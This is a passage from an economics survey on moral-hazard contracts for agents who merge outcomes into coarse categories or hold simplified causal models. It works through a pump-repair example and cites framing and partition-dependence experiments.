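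An averaging agent's categories may change. In *Cross-Validation Equilibrium* (2026), players choose their partition by cross-validation, which tests how well each partition predicts data they did not use to form their estimates. As the noise in their samples vanishes, their behaviour approaches Jehiel's equilibrium for the finest partition available to them. A contractor that merges sound and faulty repairs because it has seen few pumps opened might come to act as if it separated them once it has enough inspection reports. More reports would not help if the finer partition isn't available to the contractor.

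### Weights that depend on the description

The wording of a contract can also set the weights. Ahn and Ergin (2007), in *Framing Contingencies*, model a person who reads a list of events *E*₁, …, *E*ₙ with an outcome *x*ᵢ beside each. The person attaches a weight ν(*E*) to every listed event and values the list at

Σ *u*(*x*ᵢ) ν(*E*ᵢ) / Σ ν(*E*ⱼ),

where *u* is the value of an outcome. This looks like ordinary expected value, except that the weights need not add up: the weight of an event can differ from the combined weight of its parts. Take a health plan with a $500 deductible for surgery. A second plan lists $500 for laminotomy (a back operation) and $500 for other surgeries. The cover is the same, but a consumer who had not been thinking of laminotomies may now find surgery more likely and pay a higher premium.

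Ahn and Ergin's other example is the mathematician d'Alembert, who put the chance of at least one head in two coin tosses at 2/3 instead of 3/4. He listed three cases (heads on the first toss, heads only on the second toss, no heads) and treated them as equally likely, although the first covers two of the four possible sequences.

The rule rests on memory and attention. A named event comes to mind more easily, and nobody can make the reader forget it. But Ahn and Ergin cover only payments that are constant on each listed event, and they leave open how people value a payment that varies within one. Their rule therefore applies to the pump only when the contract lists "sound repair" and "works, hidden fault" on separate lines. A contractor with no idea how common each one is might then weight the two lines equally and so value "works" at 10.

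That figure is calculated with the chance that the pump runs fixed at its known level. Ahn and Ergin's formula spreads the weights over the whole list, so having two lines for running pumps and one for stopped pumps could also make the pump seem more likely to run. In the extreme case, a contractor that gave each of the three lines a weight of one third regardless of its effort would see no gain from effort.

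### Caution about details the agent knows it is missing

Some agents suspect that their categories leave something out. Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007), in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*, argue that such an agent may behave as if it were playing against a malevolent nature that fills in the missing details to the agent's disadvantage. They compare the agent to an investor whose only theory of the market is that something will happen tomorrow. She cannot settle on a distribution of returns because her theory fits all of them.

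Their agent first picks a menu *x* of options and later chooses an option β from it. Each function *u* is one way the options might turn out to be worth having, depending on the missing details. They give two formulas for the value of a menu:

- *W*(*x*) = min over π in Π of ∫ max over β in *x* of *u*(β) dπ(*u*)
- *W*(*x*) = ∫ max over β in *x* of [min over *u* in *U* of *u*(β)] dμ(*U*)

In the first, the agent expects to learn the details before it chooses from the menu, but it considers a set Π of probability distributions and uses the least favourable one. In the second, it expects to learn only a set *U* of possibilities, and not which of them is true.

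A contract that leaves no later choice is a menu with one option. If each category plays the part of a set *U*, the second formula makes every category worth its lowest payment:

*v*(*A*) = min *t*(*s*) over the states *s* in *A*.

"Works" is then worth nothing, because one kind of running pump pays nothing. The first formula can give a higher value. For example, a contractor who is sure only that at least 40% of running pumps are sound would value "works" at 8.

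Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, arrive at the worst case without assuming any list of states. They start from a person's ranking of verbal descriptions, such as the clauses of a contract under negotiation, where each side asks how the other could turn the wording against it. They impose two conditions on the ranking:

- A more specific description is never worse than a vaguer one that it falls under.
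- If *a* and *a*′ are each strictly better than *b*, then so is "*a* or *a*′".

They prove that a ranking satisfies both conditions exactly when the person behaves as if each description stood for a set of outcomes and judged it by the worst outcome in that set. An averaging contractor violates the first condition because, under the benchmark contract, it values "the pump works, with a hidden fault" less than "the pump works", even though the former is more specific.

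Caution makes sense if an opponent or bad luck will determine the details. Piermont and Pivato note that if the agent or an ally determines them, the reversed conditions lead the agent to judge each description by its best instance. A contractor who believed it could always ensure that its running pumps were sound would value "works" at 20.

### Taking the category to be its most familiar instance

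An agent can also think of only one state *s*\* when it thinks of the category, and set *v*(*A*) = *t*(*s*\*). The contractor, for example, pictures a running pump as a soundly repaired one, so it reads "20 for a sound repair" as "20 if it works". It values the payment at 20 without being optimistic or weighing possibilities. Auster's manager, who proceeds as if no product will ever harm a customer, is also this kind of agent.

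Averaging gives nearly the same value as this rule when one state dominates the agent's experience. If 99 of 100 running pumps had been sound, the average would be 19.8. Jehiel regards this extrapolation from common cases to rare ones as a key feature of his theory. However, the familiar instance is not always the common one. Two in three of a careless contractor's running pumps hide a fault, but a contractor who never opens them can keep picturing sound repairs for years.

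### What the benchmark contract seems to be worth

| Reading rule | Value of "works" | Perceived gain from effort | Pay expected without effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, after careful jobs | 14.3 | 1.43 | 8.6 |
| Averaging, after careless jobs | 6.7 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Equal weights on the two listed lines | 10 | 1 | 6 |
| Caution | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Familiar instance | 20 | 2 | 12 |

Effort costs 6, so none of these contractors exerts it. Effort raises the chance of a sound repair by 30 percentage points but the chance of a running pump by only 10, and the contractor uses the 10 to calculate the gain from effort. Any rule that values "works" between its lowest and highest payment implies a perceived gain of at most 2.

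The rules differ in how much they lead the contractor to expect from the contract. Without effort, it will be paid 4 on average. A contractor with the familiar instance in mind expects 12, while a cautious one expects 0 and has no reason to prefer the contract to staying at home. The lowest payments that would induce effort also depend on the rule, so a factory that knows only the contractor's categories cannot calculate them.

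### Contracts that are hard to read

A contractor who fully understands hidden faults may still misjudge a contract because the text is difficult. *A Model of Complex Contracts* (Jakobsen, 2018) treats a contract as a set of clauses. Each clause rules out some of the ways the contract might work, and together they leave only one. The agent can combine at most *K* clauses at a time, and after each step it remembers only which results are still possible for each action.

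Jakobsen compares this to a Sudoku puzzle. The player can fill in an easy puzzle one cell at a time by combining two or three rules, but gets stuck on a hard one when the next cell requires combining many rules at once.

The same procedure works for payments. Suppose each kind of running pump pays either 0 or 20, and the contract has two clauses:

1. A sound repair and a hidden fault are paid differently.
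2. If a hidden fault pays 20, so does a sound repair.

Clauses 1 and 2 together imply the benchmark contract. If a hidden fault paid 20, clause 2 would make a sound repair pay 20 too, which clause 1 forbids. So a hidden fault pays 0 and a sound repair pays 20. A contractor with *K* = 2 can work this out. A contractor with *K* = 1 can't rule out either payment for either kind of pump, because each clause alone allows both and it remembers nothing else.

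Jakobsen assumes that the agent expects the worst of whatever it cannot resolve, so this contractor values even a sound repair at zero. This looks like the caution Epstein and colleagues describe, but here the factory can remove it by writing "sound repair: 20; anything else: nothing".

Jakobsen's principal has the opposite aim. It could state the terms clearly but chooses not to. Fully rational agents would work out the terms anyway and take whatever suited them best, but a suitably complex contract can make the principal's preferred choice look best to agents with limited ability to work them out. A single contract does this for all agents whose ability is below some bound.

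Valenzuela-Stookey (2020), in *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty*, attributes the difficulty to the payments instead of the text. His agent fully understands only schedules with at most *N* different values, because estimating the odds of many events from limited data is error-prone. A cautious agent values a more complicated schedule the same as the best simple schedule that pays no more under any outcome. The benchmark contract has two values, so it is simple even for *N* = 2. But if the factory paid 20, 10, 5 and 0 on the four outcomes, a cautious contractor with *N* = 2 would value the schedule as if it paid 20 for a sound repair and nothing otherwise. The two smaller payments would cost the factory 3 on average, but the contractor would value them at nothing.

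### Experiments on splitting and naming contingencies

Psychologists have mostly tested whether descriptions change the weights people use. In *Framing, Probability Distortions, and Insurance Decisions* (1993), Johnson, Hershey and colleagues found that changes in framing led consumers to make hypothetical insurance purchases that violate basic laws of probability. Their examples from insurance markets suggest that real buyers do the same. Ahn and Ergin recount a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein that found that descriptions also affect experts. Car mechanics' estimates of how likely a particular part was to be the reason a car would not start depended on whether the list they saw named the part's components.

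Fox and Rottenstreich (2003) isolated the effect with small changes of wording. They asked some people how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the coming week, which suggests two possibilities, and asked others how likely it was that the hottest day would be Sunday, which suggests seven. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, collect the original results and repeat four of the five studies with 603 Americans recruited online:

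| Original study | Wording that suggests two possibilities | Wording that suggests several | Ding and Feldman's replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three questions with little to go on: answers of exactly one divided by the number of possibilities | 19% | 49% | Weaker effect on two questions, no consistent support on the third |
| Chance that a job applicant succeeds, after reading part of a recommendation letter: median answer | 0.40 | 0.23 | Weaker effect |
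| Choice between a fixed option and a riskier bet: share taking the bet | 23% of 74 people | 11% of 70 people | No consistent support |

The fourth study tested the opposite direction, using a wording that suggested several possibilities and was expected to raise the estimate. The estimate was higher in the original study (a mean of 0.72 against 0.61), and this result also replicated, though the effect was weaker.

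The failure in the last row of the table matters most for contracts, because a contractor chooses whether to sign and doesn't just state a probability. Other evidence on choices is mixed. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) found that market prices for *N* listed events were pulled towards a probability of 1/*N* in laboratory markets, in markets where traders bet on economic statistics, and in horse racing. Other explanations might account for any one of the paper's four studies, but it found none that accounts for all four.

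In *Partition dependence in financial aid distribution to income categories*, people at a liberal arts college divided financial aid among income brackets. They gave more to poorer households, but the amount for households earning $75,000 or less changed greatly with the form's arbitrary choice of brackets. By contrast, in *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, 300 participants chose sweets from several bowls across three experiments, and the grouping of the sweets did not affect adults' choices. However, Ding and Feldman note that Feldman and a different co-author had successfully replicated the article in which the sweets experiment first appeared.

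Part of the variation may come from how much people know. Ahn and Ergin describe an experiment in which business students at Duke University estimated graduates' salaries. Their estimates for Harvard law graduates changed a great deal depending on how the salaries were divided into ranges, while their estimates for Duke business graduates changed much less. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* explains such results by supposing that people start with equal weights on the possibilities they have been led to consider, and then add evidence.

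A contractor can start with equal weights and move towards averaging as it gains experience. Suppose it begins as if it had seen one pump of each kind. Before it has opened any running pumps, it values "works" at 10. After opening seven and finding five sound, it gives a sound repair a weight of 6/9, and its value for "works" rises to 13.3. With enough pumps, that value approaches 14.3. A factory should therefore expect wording to matter most to contractors who are new to the job. Applying this to effort is still a guess, because these experiments measured judgements, bets, prices and allocations, and nobody in them was paid to work carefully.

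### Test offers that tell the rules apart

The factory can identify the rule by asking what flat fee, paid for any running pump, the contractor would accept in place of a particular bonus. Both are paid only if the pump runs, so the contractor's estimate of the chance that it runs doesn't affect the comparison. Effort doesn't affect it either, because none of the offers below is large enough to induce any.

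| Bonus | Averaging, after careful jobs | Equal weights | Caution | Familiar instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 for a sound repair | 14.3 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 for a running pump with a hidden fault | 5.7 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin tossed after the job decides which of these two bonuses applies | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 for a sound repair, with hidden faults listed as two separate kinds | 14.3 | 6.7 | 0 | 20 |

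The first answer alone distinguishes the four columns, but not their causes. A figure of 10 could come from equal weights or from a record in which half the contractor's running pumps were sound. A figure near zero could come from caution or from a very poor record.

The second bonus shows whether the contractor is cautious. Every running pump earns one of the two bonuses, so a contractor who uses any fixed set of weights will value them at 20 in total. A total below 20 indicates caution, and a total above 20 indicates that the contractor expects the best. The coin toss between the bonuses provides a check, because it gives an even chance of 20 whichever kind of pump turns up. Only a cautious contractor values it above either bonus alone. Epstein and colleagues propose this preference for mixing two equally good options as the mark of an agent that is aware its categories are coarse.

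The factory can test whether the contractor averages over its experience or gives each line of the list equal weight by listing two kinds of hidden fault instead of one, with the payments unchanged. The contractor will value the bonus less if it weights the lines equally, and the same as before if it relies on experience. If a clearer wording of the same list changes the contractor's valuation, the cause is more likely the kind of reading difficulty that Jakobsen describes.

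Because the second bonus mentions hidden faults, the factory should ask about sound repairs first, or put each question to a different contractor. It will also get more honest answers if one of the choices, drawn at random, actually takes effect. It should make that draw before the job begins. A cautious contractor who expects the draw afterwards can treat the whole set of offers as one more coin toss, and will then seem less cautious than it is.

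## Finding the cheapest payments for an agent with coarser categories

A factory that knows its contractor's categories and reading rule can calculate the cheapest contract that gets the contractor to make the effort. It has to calculate its expected payments from how often each outcome really occurs, but predict the contractor's choice from what the contractor thinks the contract is worth.

### The optimisation problem

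The factory chooses a payment *t*(*s*) for every state to minimise its expected cost,

Σ *q*(*s*) *t*(*s*),

subject to three constraints:

- incentive: Σ [*Q*(*A*) − *P*(*A*)] *v*(*A*) ≥ *c*
- participation: Σ *Q*(*A*) *v*(*A*) − *c* ≥ 0
- limited liability: *t*(*s*) ≥ 0 in every state

The cost is a sum over the factory's states, while the first two constraints are sums over the contractor's categories. The reading rule connects them by turning the payments *t*(*s*) into the values *v*(*A*).

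*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) sets up the same kind of problem for an agent that works through a task in several steps and is wrong about where its actions lead. The principal minimises the expected payment under the true probabilities, while the incentive constraints use the agent's probabilities. That agent distinguishes every state but misjudges the odds, whereas the contractor knows the odds of its categories but may misjudge what it will be paid within them. If the contractor uses fixed weights, both problems are linear, and standard software can solve them even with many states.

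The participation constraint holds automatically here. Payments cannot be negative, so the contractor never values a category below zero. If it expects to earn at least as much with effort as without, it also expects to earn at least zero, which is what it would get by refusing. Chaigneau and colleagues drop the constraint for this reason. But the argument covers only what the contractor expects to gain, and its true gain may be smaller.

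### Constant pay within each category

The simplest contract pays the same amount for every outcome in a category. The agent's reading rule then makes no difference, because the agent arrives at the same amount whether it averages the payments, reads them cautiously or goes by the familiar instance.

As in the benchmark, each unit of expected pay on category *A* buys 1 − *P*(*A*)/*Q*(*A*) units of incentive, so the factory should pay only on the category with the highest likelihood ratio. If that ratio is *L*, and *L* is above 1, the expected cost is

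*c* / (1 − 1/*L*).

For the contractor, the ratio is 0.7/0.6, or 7/6, for "works" and 0.3/0.4, or 0.75, for "stops". The factory has to pay 60 for any running pump, so its expected cost is 42, compared with 10 in the benchmark.

The cost rises so steeply because a running pump is only weak evidence of effort. A merged category's ratio is the average of its parts' ratios, weighted by their probabilities without effort, so it is lower than the highest of them unless they are all equal. A merger therefore costs nothing if it leaves some category with the highest ratio unmerged, or if it combines only categories that share that ratio.

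| Outcomes the contractor merges | Highest ratio of any category | Expected cost with constant pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 10 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1 with 4 | 1.5 | 18 |
| 1 with 2, and 3 with 4 | 7/6 | 42 |
| 1 with 2 and 4 | 1 | No payment works |

A contractor that can only tell "sound repair" from "anything else" costs no more to motivate than one that can tell every outcome apart. Merging sound repair with another outcome is expensive, and more so when the other outcome is more common. Hidden faults and damage have the same ratio of 0.5, but hidden faults are twice as common without effort, so merging them with sound repair weakens the evidence of effort more.

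These costs assume that the factory can make a payment of any size. A contractor that sees only "works" and "stops" needs "works" to be worth 60, and under every reading rule a category is worth at most its highest payment. So a factory that cannot pay 60 for a single job cannot induce effort, although the benchmark contract needed only 20. Chaigneau and colleagues study a principal that cannot pay out more than the project produces. If higher output is always better evidence of effort, the best contract pays the agent the entire output if it is above some threshold and nothing if it is below. An extra signal then has value only if it is informative at the threshold, so an agent could merge signals at other output levels at no cost to the principal.

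Effort now costs the factory more than four times as much as before, and a factory that values the effort at less than 42 would do better to pay nothing and accept careless work. It may also look for a cheaper contract that pays different amounts for the two kinds of running pump.

### The cheapest contract under each reading rule

Suppose the contractor gives state *s* a weight *w*(*s*) when it values a category, and the weights within each category sum to one. To raise the category's value by one unit, the factory must increase the payment on *s* by 1/*w*(*s*), which costs the factory *q*(*s*)/*w*(*s*) on average. The cheapest way to reach a given value is to pay only on the state where *q*(*s*)/*w*(*s*) is lowest.

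For an averaging contractor with a record of careful jobs, the weights match the true proportions, so the ratio is 0.7 for both outcomes and the factory gains nothing by rewarding one over the other. It can pay 60 for every running pump, or 84 for a sound repair and nothing for a hidden fault, and either contract costs 42.

This tie disappears if a payment costs the principal more in one state than in another. *Opaque Contracts* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2023) describes a firm with two divisions of equal size, where taxes and other costs make each dollar of bonus four times as expensive in one division as in the other. If the firm tells each division its own bonus for meeting a target, the best bonuses are 1/3 and 4/3. It can instead tell everyone that half the staff will receive 1/4 and half will receive 2, and then pay the larger bonus only in the cheaper division. Everyone makes the same effort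 because nobody knows which bonus applies to them, and the firm's payoff rises from 0.58 to 0.60. Haupt and Hitzig require the announced distribution of payments to be true, so employees are right about the average bonus but do not know what determines which bonus they get.

Risk-averse employees, however, want compensation for not knowing which bonus they will get, and Haupt and Hitzig prove that the firm's gain from opacity shrinks to zero as risk aversion increases. Likewise, the contract that pays 84 for a sound repair would cost more than constant pay if the contractor were risk-averse.

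A cautious contractor values "works" at the lower of the two payments, so both must be at least 60. The cheapest contract is again constant pay, which costs 42.

In *Imprecise Beliefs in a Principal Agent Model*, Rigotti (2001) found that a coarse contract can be the cheapest for a cautious agent, even one that distinguishes every outcome. Rigotti's agent considers many probability distributions for each action and accepts a contract only if it is good enough under all of them. When there are two actions, the cheapest contract that induces the one requiring more effort sorts the outcomes into two groups and pays the same amount for every outcome in a group. The proof assumes that the principal's probabilities lie strictly inside the agent's range. If the principal splits a group into a higher and a lower payment, the agent judges the contract by the distribution that makes the higher payment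 least likely. The principal thinks the higher payment is more likely than that, so it expects to pay more than the agent counts on receiving.

The same thing happens with the contractor who is sure only that at least 40% of running pumps are sound. A bonus for sound repairs alone would have to be 150 to make "works" worth 60 to the contractor, and it would cost the factory 75, far more than constant pay would.

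A contractor who thinks of a sound repair whenever a pump is running considers only the payment for a sound repair. The factory can therefore pay 60 for a sound repair and nothing for a hidden fault, and the contractor will expect 60 for any running pump. The factory's expected cost falls to 30 because it pays on only half of the jobs, while the contractor expects to be paid on 70% of them.

Equal weights lead to the oddest contract. The two payments must add up to 120, and the factory saves most by putting the whole amount on the outcome that is rarer when the agent makes an effort, which is the hidden fault. The factory then pays 120 for a running pump with a hidden fault and nothing for a sound repair, at an expected cost of 24.

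Weights that differ from the true proportions always lower the factory's cost. The average of the ratios *q*(*s*)/*w*(*s*), taken with the contractor's own weights, is *Q*(*A*). Unless the ratios are all equal, at least one is smaller than *Q*(*A*), and the factory can pay on that state, to which the contractor gives too much weight.

### How the contracts perform if the contractor changes

The contractor makes the effort only if it expects to gain at least 6 from doing so. Under the rule each contract was designed for, the contractor expects 42 from careful work and a gain of exactly 6 from effort. The last three columns of the table show the gain from effort it would calculate under the same contract if it read the payments differently.

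| Designed for | Pay for sound repair | Pay for hidden fault | Expected cost with effort | Gain if the contractor learns the distinction | Gain if it averages over careful jobs | Gain if it averages over careless jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caution, or any other rule | 60 | 60 | 42 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Averaging | 84 | 0 | 42 | 25.2 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Familiar instance | 60 | 0 | 30 | 18 | 4.3 | 2 |
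| Equal weights | 0 | 120 | 24 | −24 | 3.4 | 8 |

The contract for equal weights fails if the contractor learns to tell the two kinds of running pump apart. Careless work produces twice as many hidden faults as careful work, so the contractor will stop making the effort and collect 48 per job. The factory will then pay more than under constant pay and get worse repairs.

This contract can also fail as a new contractor gains experience and moves from equal weights towards averaging. After many careful jobs, it has seen few hidden faults, so the bonus looks small and it stops making the effort. Hidden faults then become more common, and the bonus looks attractive again. Its behaviour settles where half of its running pumps have a hidden fault, because "works" is then worth exactly 60. At that point, it makes the effort on 40% of jobs and the factory pays an average of 38.4 per job.

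*Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) describes a similar cycle, which the economist Ran Spiegler calls Dieter's Dilemma. A patient mistakes a harmless symptom of a disease for its cause and considers taking a supplement that only hides the symptom. While he does not take it, the symptom and the disease occur together, so the supplement looks useful. Once he always takes it, the correlation disappears and the supplement looks useless. He ends up taking it some of the time. Spiegler calls this kind of stable outcome a personal equilibrium, meaning that the agent's actions produce data that justify those actions when interpreted through the agent's model.

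The contract that pays 84 for a sound repair has two such equilibria. A contractor with a careful record values "works" at 60 and keeps making the effort. One with a careless record values it at 28, sees a gain of only 2.8 from effort, and keeps shirking. If the factory used only a bonus for sound repairs, it would have to offer 180 to get the second contractor to start making the effort.

Some evidence suggests that such mistakes also last in practice. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a study of seaweed farmers, which found that people may never learn that a variable matters if they do not attend to it at first. They also note that economists have only begun to test these models of mistaken learning, so the evidence does not show how often a contractor would keep making such mistakes.

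Constant pay avoids both failures. The distinction doesn't affect the pay of a contractor that learns it, and a careless record gives the same value for "works" as a careful one. Among the contracts that cost 42 and motivate an averaging contractor with a careful record, only constant pay avoids both. Such a contract must pay at most 60 for a sound repair to motivate a contractor with a careless record, and at least 60 to motivate one that has learned the distinction.

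This robustness covers how the contractor reads payments, but not changes in the probabilities. If pumps ran after 61% of careless jobs instead of 60%, the gain from effort would be 5.4 and the contractor would stop making the effort. Constant pay is also generous, netting the contractor 36 per job, compared with 4 in the benchmark.

Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, studied agents that learn from results but consider only models that are all wrong. They proved that, with two actions and under mild conditions, the share of time such an agent spends on each action converges to an equilibrium. With three or more actions, it may never converge. They also constructed worst-case examples in which one of the agent's models is arbitrarily close to the truth for every action, yet the principal could earn at least 1.81 times as much from a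 correctly informed agent.

### Agents who fit a simplified model to real data

The calculations so far took the weights from a reading rule. Schumacher and Thysen (2022), in *Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations*, derive an agent's beliefs from accurate data from the agent's own work and a causal model that may leave things out. In their main example, a marketer decides whether to make cold calls (phoning people who have not agreed to it). Calls inform customers about the product but damage the firm's reputation, and sales depend on both. The marketer's model has only one path, from calls to information to sales.

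Write β₀₁ for the effect of calls on the chance that customers are well informed, and β₁₃ for the effect of information on the chance of high sales. Write β₀₂ for the effect of calls on the chance of a good reputation, which is negative, and β₂₃ for the effect of reputation on sales. Calls really change the chance of high sales by

β₀₁β₁₃ + β₀₂β₂₃.

A marketer who always makes calls thinks the change is β₀₁β₁₃. Suppose calls add 20 percentage points through information and take away 10 through reputation. The true effect is 10 points, but she believes it is 20, so half the usual difference in reward between high and low sales is enough to keep her calling.

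She does not discover her mistake from her data. Because she always calls, she sees only the sales made with a damaged reputation, which her model predicts correctly. She wrongly expects that sales would fall by 20 points if she stopped calling, when a recovering reputation would make up half of that loss. If she called only some of the time, customers would tend to be well informed when the reputation was poor, so her estimate of how information affects sales could include part of the damage from the poor reputation.

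Schumacher and Thysen ask whether the principal can exploit such an agent. As the term is used here, a contract exploits an agent if the agent's true expected gain is smaller than the gain it believed it was accepting. Schumacher and Thysen use a stricter test, under which the agent's true payoff must be lower than what it could get by refusing. Their answer depends on whether the agent's model is "perfect", meaning that whenever two variables in the model both influence a third, the model also links those two. A perfect model can still omit important variables. The marketer's model is perfect because it is a single chain, in which no variable has two causes.

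An agent who treats two correlated causes as independent can get the average result wrong. An agent with a perfect model avoids this mistake because it always allows for a correlation between causes. Schumacher and Thysen use a result of Spiegler's to show that this agent correctly predicts how often each level of output occurs in equilibrium. It therefore also predicts its expected pay correctly and accepts exactly the contracts that a fully informed agent would accept for the same work, so the principal cannot exploit it by either test.

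The principal can still gain, because it can use weaker incentives. In the marketer's case, it gains whenever the cost of making calls is low enough to make them worth inducing. At some costs, the principal will pay this marketer to make calls but would not pay a fully informed one. The gain depends on the sign of the omitted effect. If calls improved the firm's reputation, the marketer would underestimate their benefit and need stronger incentives.

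The averaging contractor is in this less convenient position. Its model is a chain from effort to a running pump to pay, and leaves out the quality of the repair. If the contractor always makes the effort, it correctly expects to be paid 42 under the contract that pays 84 for sound repairs. But effort also makes a running pump more likely to be sound. The contractor misses this benefit, so it expects effort to raise its pay by 6, when the true gain is 25.2.

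Schumacher and Thysen also found cases where the best contract makes the agent alternate between working and shirking, because alternating makes effort seem more important to the agent. The agent could discover the truth by comparing average output with and without effort, but its model implies that this comparison is unnecessary. It is plausible that a busy manager would not make the comparison, but this case requires the agent to keep its model despite having data that could reveal the error, whereas the marketer never sees such data. Schumacher and Thysen cite textile factories in India as an example of experienced people overlooking a cause. Managers there did not accept that inventory control raised productivity until consultants had worked with them and the measures had proved effective.

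### Omitted variables and signals worth paying on

Some omissions from an agent's model are harmless, as are some mergers of categories. Schumacher and Thysen compare two jobs. An ordinary marketer informs customers, while a separate team makes cold calls regardless of what she does. She can ignore both the team and the firm's reputation and still judge the effect of her own effort correctly. When the firm promotes her to head of marketing, her effort also motivates the callers, and the same omissions make her overestimate what it achieves. Adding the callers to her model does not help if the model still omits reputation.

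The general result covers agents who drop variables from a true model that is perfect. Such an agent always judges its effort correctly if and only if it keeps every variable on the paths that carry the effect of its action to output. The formal definition excludes paths whose causal direction could be reversed without changing what the model predicts. Two jobs with the same true return to effort can therefore need different incentives, because the omitted variable lies on such a path in only one of them.

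Schumacher and Thysen also adapt the informativeness principle. Their version assumes that the agent is risk-averse, that there are two actions and no lower limit on pay, and that the agent is right about how often each combination of output and an additional signal occurs in equilibrium. The cheapest contract that induces high effort then uses the signal if and only if the agent believes it carries information about effort beyond what output reveals. Holmstrom's original principle depends instead on whether the signal actually carries such information.

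Suppose the firm can measure how well informed its customers are. The best contract for a fully informed marketer would depend on both customers' information and sales. The marketer with the simplified model regards sales as a noisy consequence of information, so the firm should base her pay on information alone. The firm then no longer benefits from her exaggerated view of how calls affect sales, but information is a precise enough signal of her effort to make up for this.

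Schumacher and Thysen offer this as an explanation for executive pay that rewards good luck. A chief executive who ignores industry-wide shocks will regard rival firms' performance as uninformative about her own effort. Tying her pay to their performance would add risk, for which she would want compensation, but no incentive that she recognises. Leaving an informative signal out of the contract may therefore suit an executive who doesn't see it as informative. A competing explanation is that executives influence their boards, and the theory alone is not enough to tell which is right.

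The condition about correct beliefs matters because, if the agent misjudges how often output and the signal occur together, the principal may pay on a signal the agent considers uninformative, just to bet against the mistake. In the pump contracts, paying on the distinction between sound and faulty pumps saves the factory 18 with the equal-weights contractor, who is wrong about the mix, but nothing with the averaging contractor, who is right about it.

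### Agents with fixed biased beliefs

Most earlier work on mistaken agents assumed wrong beliefs, whether or not experience would correct them. *Optimism, overconfidence, and moral hazard* (Sinander, 2023) distinguishes overconfident agents, who overestimate their influence on output, from optimistic agents, who expect output to be higher than it will be. The marketer who always makes calls is overconfident but not optimistic, because she predicts her actual sales correctly.

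The distinction also separates two of the pump contracts when it is applied to pay instead of output. The contractor with the familiar instance in mind is optimistic, because it expects 42 and receives 30, but it underestimates the effect of effort on its pay. The contractor with equal weights is optimistic and also overestimates the effect of effort, since it expects 42 but receives 24, and it thinks effort raises its pay when effort actually lowers it. Both contracts exploit the contractor in the broader sense but not by Schumacher and Thysen's stricter test, because the contractor still nets 24 under the first and 18 under the second after the cost of effort, which is better than refusing.

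Dumav, Khan and Rigotti (2021), in *Moral Hazard with Heterogeneous Beliefs*, analyse the general problem with a risk-averse agent and beliefs that differ in any way. Even if the principal can observe effort, a fixed wage is no longer the cheapest contract. It is cheaper to pay more in states that the agent thinks are more likely than the principal does, and less in the others. Pay therefore need not rise with output. If effort is hidden and the agent is optimistic enough, these differences in pay can provide all the incentive the agent needs, and the principal pays no more than if effort were observable.

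Simulations by Yılmaz and colleagues show the same pattern over several steps. In 20 randomly generated problems, principals whose agents had a wrong model promised larger payments on average than principals whose agents had the right one, but they paid less because the agents overestimated how often they would collect. The principals were better off, and the agents earned less than they expected.

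These savings last only as long as the agent's beliefs do, and the contract can make an agent suspicious. Schumacher and Thysen consider an agent who overestimates the chance of high output when it works hard. As the cost of effort approaches zero, a contract between parties with the same beliefs approaches a fixed wage. The contract for the biased agent still pays much more after high output than after low output, because the principal is betting against the agent's beliefs. By the agent's own calculations, a nearly fixed wage would be cheaper for the principal, so the agent has reason to wonder what the principal knows. An agent with a perfect model fitted to real data doesn't get this clue, because the payments look like the cheapest way to induce the work.

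The contractor with equal weights could notice something similar if it disliked risk even slightly. By the contractor's figures, the factory would save money by paying the same amount for every running pump, but the contract offers 120 for a hidden fault and nothing for a sound repair.

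## Choosing which missing distinctions to explain and write down

The cheapest contracts for the coarse contractor cost the factory 42, 30 or 24 per job, depending on how the contractor reads payments. A contractor that distinguishes all four outcomes costs 10 per job. Explaining the outcomes is therefore worth up to 32 per job if the contractor is cautious or averages over careful jobs, 20 if it pictures every running pump as soundly repaired, and 14 if it weights the listed lines equally.

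All of this comes from distinguishing a sound repair from a hidden fault. If the factory explained only the two kinds of stoppage, constant pay would still cost 42.

The contractor also has to learn how much its effort raises the chance of a sound repair. If it believes the increase is *d*, the bonus must be 6/*d*, and the factory's expected cost is 3/*d*. The true value of *d* is 0.3. A contractor that estimates it at 0.15 needs a bonus of 40, which brings the expected cost to 20, less than half the 42 that constant pay costs. Constant pay becomes cheaper only when the contractor's estimate falls to about 0.07, so even a poorly understood explanation can be worthwhile.

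The factory gains from explaining here partly because the contractor would earn nothing by refusing the job. Suppose a contractor who pictures only sound repairs could earn a net 30 elsewhere. Once it understood the contract, it would take the job and make the effort only if it expected to be paid at least 36. If the factory keeps quiet and pays 60 for sound repairs alone, the contractor accepts because it expects to be paid 42, but the factory pays only 30 on average. Silence saves the factory 6, and the contractor nets 24 after giving up the 30 it could have earned elsewhere.

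### Incentives against participation

Auster builds a general model of this trade-off. It works as follows:

1. The agent knows only some of the principal's yes-or-no contingencies and ignores the rest.
2. Each combination of contingencies produces a different outcome. Once the agent has chosen its effort, the contingencies are independent of one another.
3. The principal can name any hidden contingency in the contract. The agent then understands it fully, including its probability.
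4. The principal sets a payment for each outcome the agent foresees and pays zero in all the others, for example through a clause that promises nothing otherwise. Those zeros do not enter the agent's estimate.
5. The agent, who is risk-averse, accepts or refuses and then chooses its effort, using its own estimate throughout.

Take a single hidden contingency that occurs with probability *h* when the agent makes the effort. Let *V* be the expected cost of the best contract if the agent's list were complete, and *V*′ the expected cost of the best contract once the hidden contingency is on the list. Silence costs (1 − *h*)*V*, because the principal pays nothing whenever the hidden contingency occurs. Disclosure costs *V*′. The principal should therefore name the contingency when

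*V* − *V*′ > *hV*.

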